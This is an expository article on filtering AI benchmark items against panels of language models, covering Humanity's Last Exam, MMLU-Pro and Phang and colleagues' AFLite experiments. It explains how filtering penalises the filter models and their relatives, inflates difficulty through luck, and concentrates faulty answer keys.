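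Phang and colleagues describe three early examples. For ANLI, writers tried to fool BERT and RoBERTa on the same kind of task as SNLI. For AdversarialQA, a question-answering test, they tried to fool BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa. Dynabench turned the approach into a platform where people could keep adding questions. Unlike AFLite, these projects had no existing pool of items to select from. Writers can also learn a particular model's weak points from the feedback and aim at them.

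### Humanity's Last Exam

Current language models can answer most questions without training on similar ones, so a test-maker no longer needs embeddings or classifiers and can put each candidate question to several models. The best-known test built this way is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level academic questions. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe how they built it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*.

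Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics, wrote the questions. Each question first went to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and questions without images also went to o1-mini and o1-preview. A short-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could pass even if one model got it right, to allow for a lucky guess.

Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Human reviewers and the organisers reduced these to about 6,000 candidates, and the public test has 2,500. About 19% of attempts passed, which probably understates the share of distinct questions that passed. When a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged writers to change the question, for instance by adding answer choices.

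The panel models scored above zero on the finished test, with GPT-4o at 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro at 4.6% and o1 at 8.0%. An earlier version of the paper, *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), gives scores of 3.0% to 13.4% for four models outside the panel. The consortium attributes the panel's correct answers to randomness, since a model can answer the same question differently each time. A model that solves a question in one attempt out of five will fail a single check 80% of the time, but will then get the question right in about a fifth of later tests. The consortium therefore warns that small gains near zero are weak evidence of progress. It also acknowledges that the low scores are partly by design.

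Repeated attempts reduce this element of luck. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of business judgment, pairs each question with a checklist of facts that a good answer should contain. Two models from different families attempted each question, and the question passed the filter only if their answers covered no more than 60% of the checklist, averaged over five runs.

### Panels with other rules

Other recent tests are less strict than HLE. For *ARCH-B* (2026), a test of architectural comprehension that includes images, a program generated 2,200 questions. Four models (Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Pixtral Large and GPT-4.1) attempted all of them, and 1,013 questions went on to manual review because at most two models had answered them correctly.

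*OfficeQA Pro* (2026) contains questions that a system has to answer by searching a collection of documents. It first dropped questions that models could answer from memory, which left 246. It then ran two agents, built on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, and dropped only the questions both got right. The final set has 133 questions.

*HeurekaBench* (2026), a test for AI research assistants, uses the same rule for its multiple-choice questions, with GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet as the filter models. The stated purpose of the filter is to exclude questions that a model can answer from what it learned in training, which is closer to AFLite's aim than to a search for hard items. Such a filter also becomes outdated. *OfficeQA Pro* reports that newer models can answer some of its questions from memory.

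*Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Justin Li, 2026) gives two more examples. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the multiple-choice exam MMLU, dropped questions that more than half of eight models answered correctly. BigCodeBench-Hard keeps programming tasks that fewer than half of a panel of models solved and that meet some other criteria.

| Test | Filter models | An item stays if | Before | After |
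|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE | 4 or 6 | None is right (at most one for multiple choice) | Over 70,000 attempts | About 13,000 |
| ARCH-B | 4 | At most two are right | 2,200 | 1,013 |
| OfficeQA Pro | 2 | At least one is wrong | 246 | 133 |
| MMLU-Pro, questions from MMLU | 8 | At most four are right | 14,042 | 6,580 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | A panel | Fewer than half are right | 1,140 | 148 |

The panels account for only part of the last two reductions. The MMLU-Pro figure also reflects a later review, and Li could not tell which questions the filter removed and which the review did.

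A panel's scores can also be used to select whole groups of items. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) started from 599 candidate tasks, on which leading models scored so high that the results barely separated them. The tasks are grouped into "worlds", and only worlds with at least 16 approved tasks were eligible. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro attempted the tasks, and the ten worlds with the lowest average scores on their 16 hardest tasks became the test. Ranking always fills the test, even if the models score high on every world, whereas a fixed pass mark may not.

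### What each rule keeps

Under most of these rules, *M* models attempt an item, and the test-maker drops it if at least *t* of them get it right. With a single filter model, *M* and *t* are both 1. The any-member rule, which HLE uses for short answers, has several models but keeps *t* at 1. A threshold rule sets *t* higher. ARCH-B, for example, drops an item if at least 3 of 4 models get it right. The most lenient rule, which OfficeQA Pro uses, drops an item only if all *M* models get it right.

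Suppose that each model has the same probability *q* of answering an item correctly, independently of the others. The probability that the item stays is then

P(stays) = Σ C(M, j) qʲ (1 − q)ᴹ⁻ʲ, summed over j from 0 to t − 1

where C(M, j) is the number of ways to choose *j* models from *M*. The table applies this to a single filter model and to three rules for a panel of four.

| Chance that a model is right (q) | Single filter model | Any-member rule | Threshold, drop at 3 of 4 | Drop only if all 4 are right |
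|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 66% | 99.6% | 99.99% |
| 30% | 70% | 24% | 92% | 99% |
| 50% | 50% | 6% | 69% | 94% |
| 70% | 30% | 0.8% | 35% | 76% |
| 90% | 10% | 0.01% | 5% | 34% |

A single filter model lets through one in ten of the items that models nearly always solve. A panel of four models removes almost all of these items if it drops every item that any member solves. But this rule also discards a third of the items that models solve only 10% of the time, because any of the four may answer correctly by luck, and a larger panel discards even more. If the rule instead drops items that a fixed share of the panel solves, a larger panel separates easy items from hard ones more sharply. Real models share errors, especially within a model family, so four related models may filter little better than one.

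The published counts for ARCH-B allow a comparison on real questions. Of these, 147 were solved by no model, 256 by exactly one, and 610 by exactly two. The figures for a single filter model are averages over the four possible choices, and they are given as ranges because the number of questions solved by exactly three models is not public.

| Rule applied to ARCH-B's pool | Questions kept | Average accuracy of the four models on them |
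|---|---|---|
| Any-member rule | 147 | 0% |
| Drop if two or more are right | 403 | 16% |
| Drop if three or more are right (the actual rule) | 1,013 | 36% |
| Single filter model | 644 to 941 | 31% to 45% |

These accuracies are based on the same answers used to select the questions, so a second run would probably give higher scores under the any-member rule, as it did for HLE. With a single filter model, the average combines a score of zero for that model with an average of between 42% and 60% for the other three. Many of the selected questions would therefore have been failed by only the filter model, or by it and one other.

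The any-member rule avoids that by keeping only questions that the whole panel fails. This leaves the most room for future models to improve, but a question that every current model fails cannot help rank them. It may also be a bad question, since a wrong answer key makes every model appear to fail. ARCH-B treated the 147 unsolved questions as possibly ambiguous or invalid for this reason. A threshold rule is better for comparing current systems because it keeps questions that some models can answer and others cannot.

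## Does a filtered test disadvantage the models used to build it?

Suppose models A, B and C each answer 80% of a pool of 1,000 items correctly, and a test-maker keeps only the 200 items that A fails. B fails half of those, and C, which is related to A, fails 80% of them. On the filtered test, A scores 0%, B 50% and C 20%, although all three scored the same on the full pool.

If the models' errors were independent, B and C would still score 80% on A's 200 items, as they do on the whole pool, and the filter would have made the test harder only for A. Filtering with one model works only because other models share its errors, and some share more of them than others, which makes the test unfair.

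A's score of zero overstates its disadvantage, because the same answers were used to select the items. If A attempted the 200 items again, it would probably get some right, as the panel models did on Humanity's Last Exam.

### Eighteen filter models on four tests

The main controlled experiment is by Phang and colleagues. Its models are now outdated, but its design is clean. They used 18 pretrained models with 45 million to 1.5 billion parameters, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. They filtered four English tests: the sentence-pair tests MNLI and SNLI, and the multiple-choice commonsense tests Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. They used each model in turn as the filter model for AFLite, then evaluated all 18 on every filtered test.

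The models under test were trained on the full training data, so only the test items changed. AFLite used embeddings from separate copies of the models, which were trained on a small part of that data. Phang and colleagues averaged the results over three training runs and three filtering runs.

Stronger filter models made the tests harder for almost every model. The strongest, a large DeBERTa, produced the MNLI set on which no model scored above 45%, where guessing would give about 33%. A few of the weakest models did slightly better as the filter model got stronger, possibly because they rely on crude rules of thumb. A weak filter model removes the items those rules get right and leaves the ones they get wrong, while a strong filter model removes some of both.

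The ranking of the 18 models depended on which model was used to filter the test, even excluding cases in which a model was given a test filtered with its own base model. In the excluded cases, all but the weakest, which could not drop any further, fell several places, and none rose.

Phang and colleagues suggest that the reordering occurs either because filtered data is unreliable for comparing models, or because strong filter models leave items so hard that scores approach chance and the order becomes largely random. Chance can explain much of the reordering on MNLI and SNLI, where the models ended up between about 35% and 45%. If 1,000 items remained, a score of 40% would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, while neighboring models would be only 0.6 points apart if all 18 were spread evenly over that range.

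Random shuffling can't explain everything, though. On Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, the order varied with the filter model even though most models stayed far above chance and the stronger ones still tended to rank higher. Random shuffling would also have moved some low-ranked models up when their own base did the filtering. None did, which is the best evidence in the study that the penalty for filter models is real.

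### Disputed labels

Five people chose a label for each test item in MNLI and SNLI, and the item counted as valid if at least three agreed. Phang and colleagues used these votes to study what kinds of items remain after filtering. The table shows the average agreement on the items left by some of the filter models.

| Filter model | Agreement, MNLI | Agreement, SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| None (full test) | 88.5% | 88.1% |
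| MiniBERTa, the weakest | 87.2% | 85.8% |
| BERT-Base | 81.3% | 79.2% |
| RoBERTa-Large | 75.4% | 75.0% |
| DeBERTa-v3-Large, the strongest | 73.2% | 73.2% |

Agreement averaged 73%, which is between a three-to-two vote (60%) and a four-to-one vote (80%). On the items that AFLite removed in its first round, agreement was about 90% regardless of which model did the filtering. The surviving items may be difficult, ambiguous or mislabeled, and the votes alone aren't enough to determine which.

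Disputed items can still be useful. Phang and colleagues suggest collecting more labels for them and asking models to predict how people's answers divide. But the usual scoring counts only the majority label as correct, so when people are closely split, a model's rank depends on whether it picks the label with slightly more votes. Phang and colleagues also suggest filtering with several different models to reduce the penalty for any one of them. They did not test this, and they note that it would not fix the labels, because every filter model disproportionately selected disputed items.

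### Tests written to fool a model

Phang and colleagues found signs of the same penalty in tests that people wrote to fool a particular model, though the evidence is much thinner. ANLI's writers targeted BERT-Large in the first round and RoBERTa-Large in the next two. About half of the 18 models scored at chance on the first round. On the later rounds, nearly all did except the largest DeBERTa models, and RoBERTa-Large scored markedly below chance. A model that doesn't know the answers should score at chance, so a score well below that suggests that someone picked the items for that model's particular mistakes.

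AdversarialQA has a separate set of questions for each of its three target models. As before, all models scored lower when the target was stronger, and the targets seemed to do somewhat worse than their strength would suggest. Only two of the target models, BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large, were among the 18 models, so Phang and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about the size of the penalty.

### What one vote on a panel costs

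Recent tests mostly use a panel of models to filter items. In *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, Li proves that a panel member's own vote can never raise its score, provided that the same answers are used for voting and scoring. The vote matters only for items on which the rest of the panel is exactly at the threshold. The test keeps such an item if the member fails it and drops it if the member solves it.

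To measure the cost, replace the member with an outside model and filter again. Let *e* be the number of items that stay only when the member votes, all of which it fails, and *l* the number that stay only when the outside model votes, all of which the member solves. If H items stay when the member votes, and s is its score on the items that stay when it doesn't, then giving up its seat raises its score by

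gain = (e × s + l × (1 − s)) / H

None of these terms can be negative. For example, suppose a member solves 60 of 200 kept items (30%), and *e* and *l* are both 10. Removing its vote replaces ten items it fails with ten it solves. It then solves 70 of 200 (35%), so its vote had lowered its score by 5 percentage points.

Li measured the disadvantage to panel members by drawing random panels from stored results. On the programming test BigCodeBench, under the rule for its Hard version, a panel member lost 4.07 points with eight models on the panel and 0.39 with 96. On MMLU, under MMLU-Pro's rule, the loss fell from 6.48 points with eight models to 1.03 with 64. A larger panel is therefore a well-supported way to reduce the effect of a model's own vote, but it did not eliminate the extra loss caused by related models on the same panel. That extra loss was at most 0.25 points on BigCodeBench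 and ranged from 0.25 to 1.26 points on MMLU.

Much of the penalty comes from scoring models on the same answers used to filter the test. BigCodeBench states each task in two formats, one detailed and one brief. When eight-model panels voted with answers to the detailed format and Li scored the members on the brief one, the loss was 1.24 points instead of 4.05. Across a range of panel sizes, about a third of the penalty remained. Scoring new answers is therefore an easy but partial remedy. Rerunning the same prompts would probably help less than changing the format, because failures caused by a particular wording would recur.

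### Relatives that never voted

A test-maker can also leave the filter models out of the ranking. This removes the penalty for their own votes, but other models from the same lines stay in the ranking. Li tested the effect on these related models using eight-model panels for BigCodeBench. Some panels had four members from one line, while others had only one from that line and the rest from other lines. Models from that line that had never voted scored 0.66 points lower when the panel included four of its members rather than one, after adjusting for changes in similar models from unaffected lines. The effect was detectable in six of the seven lines.

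That is direct evidence for mixed panels, though the benefit is small. Spreading the panel's seats across model lines lowered the scores of the lines that gained one by no more than about a quarter of a point. *ARCH-B* uses a mixed panel of four screening models from four developers. Li did not test whether a mixed panel gives a more accurate ranking, which is what a test-maker wants to know.

Four of the eight models used to filter MMLU-Pro belonged to the Llama-2 line. Stored runs on the original MMLU questions exist for five of the eight, but these are not the runs used for filtering. On the questions that MMLU-Pro retained, the five models lost an average of 1.68 points relative to uninvolved systems of similar overall accuracy. None of 53,130 comparison groups of uninvolved systems lost as much. Results varied widely among the five models. Llama-2-13b lost 5.36 points and Llama-2-7b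 lost 2.02, while Yi-6B gained 1.06.

The evidence from MMLU-Pro's own questions, which have up to ten options, is weaker. The average loss was similar, at 1.57 points, but 687 of 5,005 comparison groups lost at least that much, so the loss may be ordinary variation.

The ranking changed most among descendants of the filter models. Li compared 154 systems, about half of them descendants, and found 36 pairs whose order clearly reversed between the full set of MMLU questions and the retained ones. In all 36, the system that fell behind descended from Llama-2-7b or Llama-2-13b. The order was fairly stable among the other systems. Among filter models and unrelated systems that scored at least 30% on the retained questions, 7 of 595 pairs changed order, compared with 1 to 8 on random subsets of the same size. Most of the other changes involved systems scoring close to the 25% expected from guessing,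 much as on Phang and colleagues' hardest tests.

These results can't prove that the panel caused the reversals, because people reviewed MMLU-Pro's questions after the models had filtered them. The panel is still the most likely cause, because the reversals are concentrated in the Llama-2 line. Leaving only the eight filter models out of the ranking would not have revealed this pattern, so Li recommends reporting their relatives separately too.

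*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, addresses the opposite concern, that models used in filtering might gain an advantage. It compares 15 models from the five families used in filtering with three from outside them (Grok-4, GLM-4.5 and Kimi-K2). As evidence against an advantage, the paper cites the scores of two models from the same family, 9.06 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 9.36 for Claude Opus 4.1. But Opus may simply be the better model, and three outside models are few for a comparison.

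### Do unrelated models make the same mistakes?

Another remedy is to filter with models from families that the test will not rank. How well this works depends on whether models share errors mainly with others in their family. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined multiple-choice answers from 349 models on one leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard (13% expected from random choice) and 60% on the second (33% expected).

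This agreement was higher between models that shared a developer or architecture, and also between more accurate models. On the larger leaderboard, a shared developer added 6.6 percentage points and a shared architecture another 7.6, while having both models one standard deviation more accurate than average added about 5. On the smaller leaderboard, higher accuracy added 13.5 points and a shared developer only 2.2. A strong filter model from an outside family will therefore still share many errors with the strong models under test. This helps make the test hard for them, but filtering may affect strong and weak models differently.

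Kim and colleagues measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer. A filter's effect depends on whether the models fail the same items, so these figures are only an indirect guide to it. Models with different family names can also make very similar errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 chose the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A test-maker who used one to filter a test for the other would have thought them unrelated.

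Shared errors are hard to measure. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. It defines an error as the predicted probability minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0. Because the outcome is the same for every model, the errors would be highly correlated even if the forecasts were unrelated. If yes and no were equally common, two models that picked probabilities at random between 0 and 1 would have an error correlation of 0.75. The reported figures are therefore weak evidence that the three models make similar forecasts.

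Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for patterns in the errors of 24 models beyond differences in overall skill. The largest was a preference for certain answer letters, which depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. When Ali gave a model credit for a question only if it answered correctly under every rotation of the options, little of this structure remained, and most of what did involved near-duplicate models. Letter preferences could also explain some of the agreement on wrong answers that Kim and colleagues measured. A test-maker can reduce this problem by rotating the options before filtering, whichever families the filter models come from.

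### A current example with one filter model

Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tests this more directly with current models. The study started with 11,990 multiple-choice questions from Ukraine's examination for appellate judges. Ovcharov gave Claude Haiku 4.5 each question's four options without the question itself, in eight random orders, and dropped the questions it got right at least five times. This left 8,128. As with AFLite, the aim was to remove questions that give away their own answers rather than to find hard ones.

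With the questions still hidden, Haiku scored 20.4% on the remaining items, below the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-5.6 scored 51.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 32.0%. Most other models scored about what they would get from their preferences for certain answer positions alone. The filter had removed the clues Haiku could use but left many that stronger models could still use.

Sonnet 4.6, Haiku's closest relative, chose the same option as Haiku 42% of the time, less often than Mistral's Pixtral Large (53%) or Amazon's Nova Pro (50%). Models that agreed more with Haiku tended to lose more from the filtering. The correlation was 0.89 over 12 models, but it fell to 0.58 without one model that nearly always answers A. For a filter of this kind, a small sample of the models' answers would be a better guide to which ones it will affect than who developed them.

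The penalty is much less clear when the models can read the questions. On a sample of 600, Haiku answered 80.5% of the dropped questions correctly and 57.5% of the kept ones, a difference of 23 points. GPT-5.6 had nearly perfect scores on both, and for the other eleven models the difference ranged from about 10 to 28 points. Haiku ranked fourth of 13 on the dropped questions and fifth on the kept ones. The selection targeted Haiku's ability to guess from the options, so it had little effect on Haiku's rank in the ordinary exam. A test-maker who filters on the same task that the test will score can't count on such a small effect.

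### Close rankings depend on the mix of items

Even a small tilt toward one model family's weaknesses could decide a close ranking. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) studied this by rebuilding tests from the items that depend least on family. DIF, or differential item functioning, is a term from educational testing. It means that test-takers of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of answering an item correctly. In this study, the groups are the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi model families.

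In their statistical model, the chance of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(η + b + δ)))

where η describes how well the model's abilities match the item, *b* is how easy the item is, and δ is the remaining effect of the family. Suppose η + b is 0, which gives a 50% chance without any family effect. If δ is 0.5 for Qwen and −0.5 for Llama, a Qwen model has a 62% chance and an equally able Llama model 38%. An item's family dependence is the gap between its highest and lowest δ, which is 1 here if the other three families fall in between.

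Zheng and Yang kept the half of the items with the smallest gaps, while preserving the mix of subjects and difficulty. They split the models into two groups by owner (the person or organisation that had released each model), with half of the owners in each group. They chose the items using one group and ranked the models in the other, then swapped the two groups. For comparison, they drew 1,000 random subsets of the same size and mix. The table covers pairs of models from different families whose scores on the full test differed by at most one percentage point.

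| Test | Close pairs | Order reversed on low-dependence items | Order reversed on random subsets (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% |

On MMLU-Pro, the new set of items reversed the order of close pairs of models almost half the time. The overall rankings hardly changed, with a Kendall's tau of 0.900 to 0.948 between the full tests and the rebuilt ones. On WinoGrande, the new set reversed close pairs no more often than random subsets did, which was about a third of the time.

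Model family accounts for only part of the effect. In the other four tests, close pairs from the same family also reversed about 10 points more often than on random subsets. The excess for pairs from different families was 7 to 18 points larger. Adjusting for ability in a different way reduced the total excess to between 7.5 and 23.1 points. No family gained on every test, so the results don't show that existing tests systematically favor a particular family, such as Llama. Zheng and Yang do not claim that the rebuilt tests are better.

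Their study did not filter items by model failures, so it does not measure the filter-model penalty. It does show that a lead of less than a point can depend on the mix of items in a test, and a filter model changes that mix. Someone who deliberately chose items to favor one model could move scores much further. Li describes a 2026 study in which Lee and colleagues sorted questions by two features that predicted whether Llama or Qwen descendants would do better. Depending on the questions chosen, a near-tie between the two families became a gap of 6 to 11 points in either direction.

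Splitting the models by owner, as Zheng and Yang do, can also remedy the disadvantage, because no model is then tested on items it was used to select. But many owners release versions of the same base model, so items selected with a Llama-based model in one half can still be hard for a Llama-based model in the other. Li leaves open how much of the penalty carries over this way.

### Estimators and artificial crowds in translation

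Sentinel-src does not translate, so it cannot fill a test with its own translation failures. But it was trained on ratings of particular past systems, and the texts it selects could be harder for similar systems. *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* includes a preliminary check. Proietti and colleagues computed the tau between predicted difficulty and human ratings separately for each system that translated the WMT24 texts from English into at least five languages.

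For most systems, the level of agreement fell within a narrow range. The exceptions were ONLINE-B, an anonymised online translation service whose ratings agreed more than average with Sentinel-src-24, and Gemini-1.5-Pro, whose ratings agreed less than average with both Sentinel-src-24 and the artificial crowd. A test selected with Sentinel-src-24 might therefore be unusually hard for ONLINE-B, and one selected with either method might be unusually easy for Gemini-1.5-Pro.

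Small differences in tau could matter for a ranking. Suppose tau is 0.23 for one system and 0.13 for another, and each system's ratings have a standard deviation of 15 points. By the earlier bell-curve formula for selection from a pool, keeping the top 10% of texts would lower the first system's average by about 9 points and the second's by about 5, so two systems with equal averages before filtering would end up about 4 points apart.

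Proietti and colleagues could not tell whether the two exceptions reflect bias or chance variation, because each average covers only a few languages. The ratings used to train Sentinel-src-24 stop at 2023, before the release of Gemini-1.5-Pro, so the estimator may be less accurate at predicting what is hard for newer systems. That would not explain Gemini's low agreement with the artificial crowd, which was not trained on difficulty ratings. When a system's ratings cluster near 100, there is also less variation to predict, which lowers tau even if the predictions are unbiased.

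An artificial crowd, by contrast, necessarily puts its own members at a disadvantage if their scored translations also count on the finished test. If one member translates a text badly, the crowd's average difficulty for that text rises, and the text is more likely to enter the test. Mistakes by systems outside the crowd don't affect which texts are selected.

A simple model gives an idea of the size. Assume that the metric judges translations perfectly, that *n* systems form the crowd, and that text difficulty has the same correlation ρ between any two systems. The crowd's prediction then has a correlation with actual difficulty of

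c = √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n) for a member, and ρ / c for an outsider

With four members and ρ at 0.28, roughly the level among the WMT24 machine systems, these correlations are 0.68 for a member and 0.41 for an outsider. Keeping the top 10% of texts would lower a member's average by about 18 points and an outsider's by about 11. With 16 members, the difference shrinks from 7 points to about 2. Real metrics make many errors, so the difference in human ratings would be smaller. But if the same metric also scores the final test, its errors do not reduce the difference.

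Proietti and colleagues therefore say that an artificial crowd is suitable only if the test will evaluate models outside the crowd. Li's results suggest caution about models related to those in the crowd as well. For instance, all three translation systems in Xu and colleagues' search for hard topics came from Google. The topics they found may be somewhat harder for Google's later systems than for competitors' systems, even if none of the original three appears in the ranking.

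## How much of the selected difficulty is noise, faulty items or a quirk of the scoring metric?

A model can fail an item because of bad luck, a wrong answer key, or a scorer that marks a good answer as bad. A test-maker who keeps the items that models fail will keep items failed for these reasons along with the hard ones.

### Failures that were only bad luck

Suppose a pool has 900 easy items, which a model answers correctly 90% of the time, and 100 hard ones, which it answers correctly 10% of the time. In one run, the model fails about 90 of the easy items and 90 of the hard ones. Keeping only the failed items gives a test of about 180 items, half of them easy. The model scored 0% on these items in the first run, but in a second run it gets about 81 of the easy items and 9 of the hard ones right, so it scores about 50%, although neither the model nor the items have changed.

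This is called regression to the mean. An extreme result is usually partly luck, and the luck doesn't carry over to the next measurement. Repeating the run before selecting removes most of the problem:

| Failures required | Easy items kept | Hard items kept | Score on a further run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 2 | 9 | 81 | 18% |
| 3 | 1 | 73 | 11% |

Requiring two failures removes nine of the hard items and nine tenths of the easy ones. Requiring a third failure has less effect, because the score is already approaching the 10% that the model gets on hard items.

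The table assumes independent runs, which is more realistic if the wording or option order changes between runs. *Humanity's Last Exam* attributes the panel models' above-zero scores on the finished test (HLE) to this kind of luck.

Regression to the mean also affects graded scores. If *m* is the pool's average score and *r* is the correlation between two ratings of the same item, then

expected second rating = m + r × (first rating − m)

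If ratings average 84 and two raters' scores have a correlation of 0.5, a translation that one rater gave 44 points would get about 64 from the next. Averaging four independent ratings raises the correlation to 0.8, so a translation with an average of 44 would be expected to get 52 when rated again. Sentinel-src avoids this problem because it selects texts without using their ratings, which makes the ratings people give afterwards a fresh measurement. Its predictions of which texts are difficult may still be wrong.

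### Wrong keys survive every rerun

In a hypothetical pool of 10,000 questions, 2% have a wrong answer key. A model answers 95% of the 9,800 sound questions correctly and fails the other 490. If the scorer also marks the model wrong on all 200 questions with a wrong key, the model has 690 apparent failures, 29% of which come from wrong keys. A better model, with 99% accuracy on the sound questions, fails only 98 of them. Under the same scoring, wrong keys account for 200 of its 298 apparent failures, or 67%.

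In general, if *e* is the share of wrong keys in the pool and *a* is the model's accuracy on sound questions, the share of wrong keys among its apparent failures is

e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − a))

For a model with 80% accuracy, the same pool would give only 9%. The problem is therefore worst on nearly saturated tests, where test-makers have the most reason to look for hard items.

These figures assume that a model always fails an item whose key is wrong. But a model may match a wrong key because it makes the same mistake as the question's writer, picks that option by chance, or has memorised the published answers. If it matched a fifth of the wrong keys, the shares would fall from 29% and 67% to 25% and 62%.

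Selecting only questions that a model fails in repeated runs can further increase the share with wrong keys. Suppose the 95% model fails sound questions at random, with a 5% chance on each question in each run. Only about 25 sound questions would then fail twice, but all 200 questions with wrong keys would, making up 89% of the selected set. If the model instead fails the same 490 sound questions every time, the share stays at 29%. Real tests probably fall in between. A strict panel rule has the same side effect, because it removes questions that at least one model can solve but keeps almost every question with a wrong key. The low agreement among annotators on items that survived AFLite may have a similar cause.

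### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

HLE is the most closely audited of the filtered tests. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the research company FutureHouse found published literature contradicting the answers to about 29% of HLE's chemistry and biology questions. HLE's organisers then had experts check a similar group of questions and put the rate at 18%, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to count a question as disputed. Much of the gap may therefore come from how each audit counts disagreement.

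*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked all 2,500 HLE questions. Outside experts judged the question, the answer and the worked solution separately, and several leading models attempted each question eight times. Internal experts then decided which questions were sound. For faulty questions that looked fixable, two independent teams proposed corrections, and internal experts chose or combined them. Of the 2,500 questions, 668 passed unchanged, 1,143 passed after correction, and 689 remained uncertain.

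Fewer than 73% of HLE questions have errors that affect scoring, because some of the corrected questions were wrong only in the worked solution. The uncertain group also includes questions that may be sound but fall in fields such as engineering and the humanities, where Zhai and colleagues did not attempt corrections.

The models' scores allow a better estimate. The table covers text-only questions, and "edited" means that the question or its answer changed.

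| Model | All questions, original | All questions, corrected | Edited questions, original | Edited questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
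| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 points on the edited questions and 10.0 on the whole test. Since the other questions did not change, the edited ones must make up about 10.0/38.0, or 26%, of the test. The same calculation for the other models gives 24% to 29%. These estimates are close to FutureHouse's figure, though some edits only repaired notation.

Before correction, the models scored 8% to 20% on the edited questions, so models usually, but not always, fail faulty questions. After correction, every model did at least as well on these questions as on the corrected test as a whole, and most did clearly better. Many of these questions probably passed HLE's filter because they were faulty rather than hard. However, Zhai and colleagues used model answers as supporting evidence when correcting questions, which may have biased the new answer keys towards answers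 that models tend to give.

Some corrections are also debatable. One question is about speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each word. The question asks what the acceptance rate would be if the same model did both jobs. The original answer key was "less than 1", because the two steps can round numbers differently on real hardware. The new key is exactly 1, which is correct in theory. A model that gave this textbook answer would have been marked wrong under the original key, but an engineer could reasonably defend that key.

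Correcting the faults separated Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max, which had been tied, and left the rest of the ranking unchanged. The faults mainly lowered every model's score, at least among models this far apart.

The filter could have raised the share of faulty questions. About 13,000 of the 70,000 attempts to submit a question passed it. If faulty questions always passed, a fault rate of 5% among the attempts would have become about 27% after filtering. This estimate is rough because writers could resubmit a question and people later reviewed those that passed. The reviewers also checked the questions less than their difficulty required. According to The Decoder, they spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to verify its accuracy fully. An audit of questions that the filter rejected would help separate the effect of the filter from that of limited review.

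### Finding faulty items from response patterns

Expert audits are expensive, so it helps to know which items to check first. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, look for items on which weak models do better than strong ones. In this invented example, five models answer two questions:

| Model | Total score | Sound question | Question with a wrong key |
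|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | Right | Wrong |
| B | 80 | Right | Wrong |
| C | 70 | Right | Right |
| D | 60 | Wrong | Wrong |
| E | 50 | Wrong | Right |

The correlation between being marked right on the question and the total score is 0.87 for the sound question and −0.58 for the faulty one. The strong models give the correct answer to the faulty question, so its wrong answer key marks them wrong.

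Truong and colleagues derive this test from the common assumption that a model's total score summarises its ability. If that is true, a more able model has a better chance on every item, so results on any two items should correlate positively across models. They use three statistics to check this. The first is the item's correlation with the total score, as in the example. The second compares the item's covariance with the other items to what chance would produce. The third, which they used for the main results, is the average tetrachoric correlation. It assumes that a model answers an item correctly when a hidden continuous score passes a threshold, and estimates how strongly the hidden scores for two items correlate.

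They applied the method to nine benchmarks, including school mathematics, medical exams, Thai exams and a safety test, and gave human reviewers the 50 most suspicious items from each. The reviewers found real faults in 42 of the 50 items (84%) on the benchmark where precision was highest. Precision was lower on the other eight.

Precision is also hard to interpret without a base rate. In a separate check of the first 100 questions of GSM8K, a school mathematics test, Truong and colleagues found about 30 invalid. One was ambiguous, one had a wrong answer key, and the other 28 had grading faults, in which the scoring program rejected a correct answer. On one question, the program accepted "$7" but not "$7.00". A random sample of GSM8K would therefore have a precision of about 30% under these criteria.

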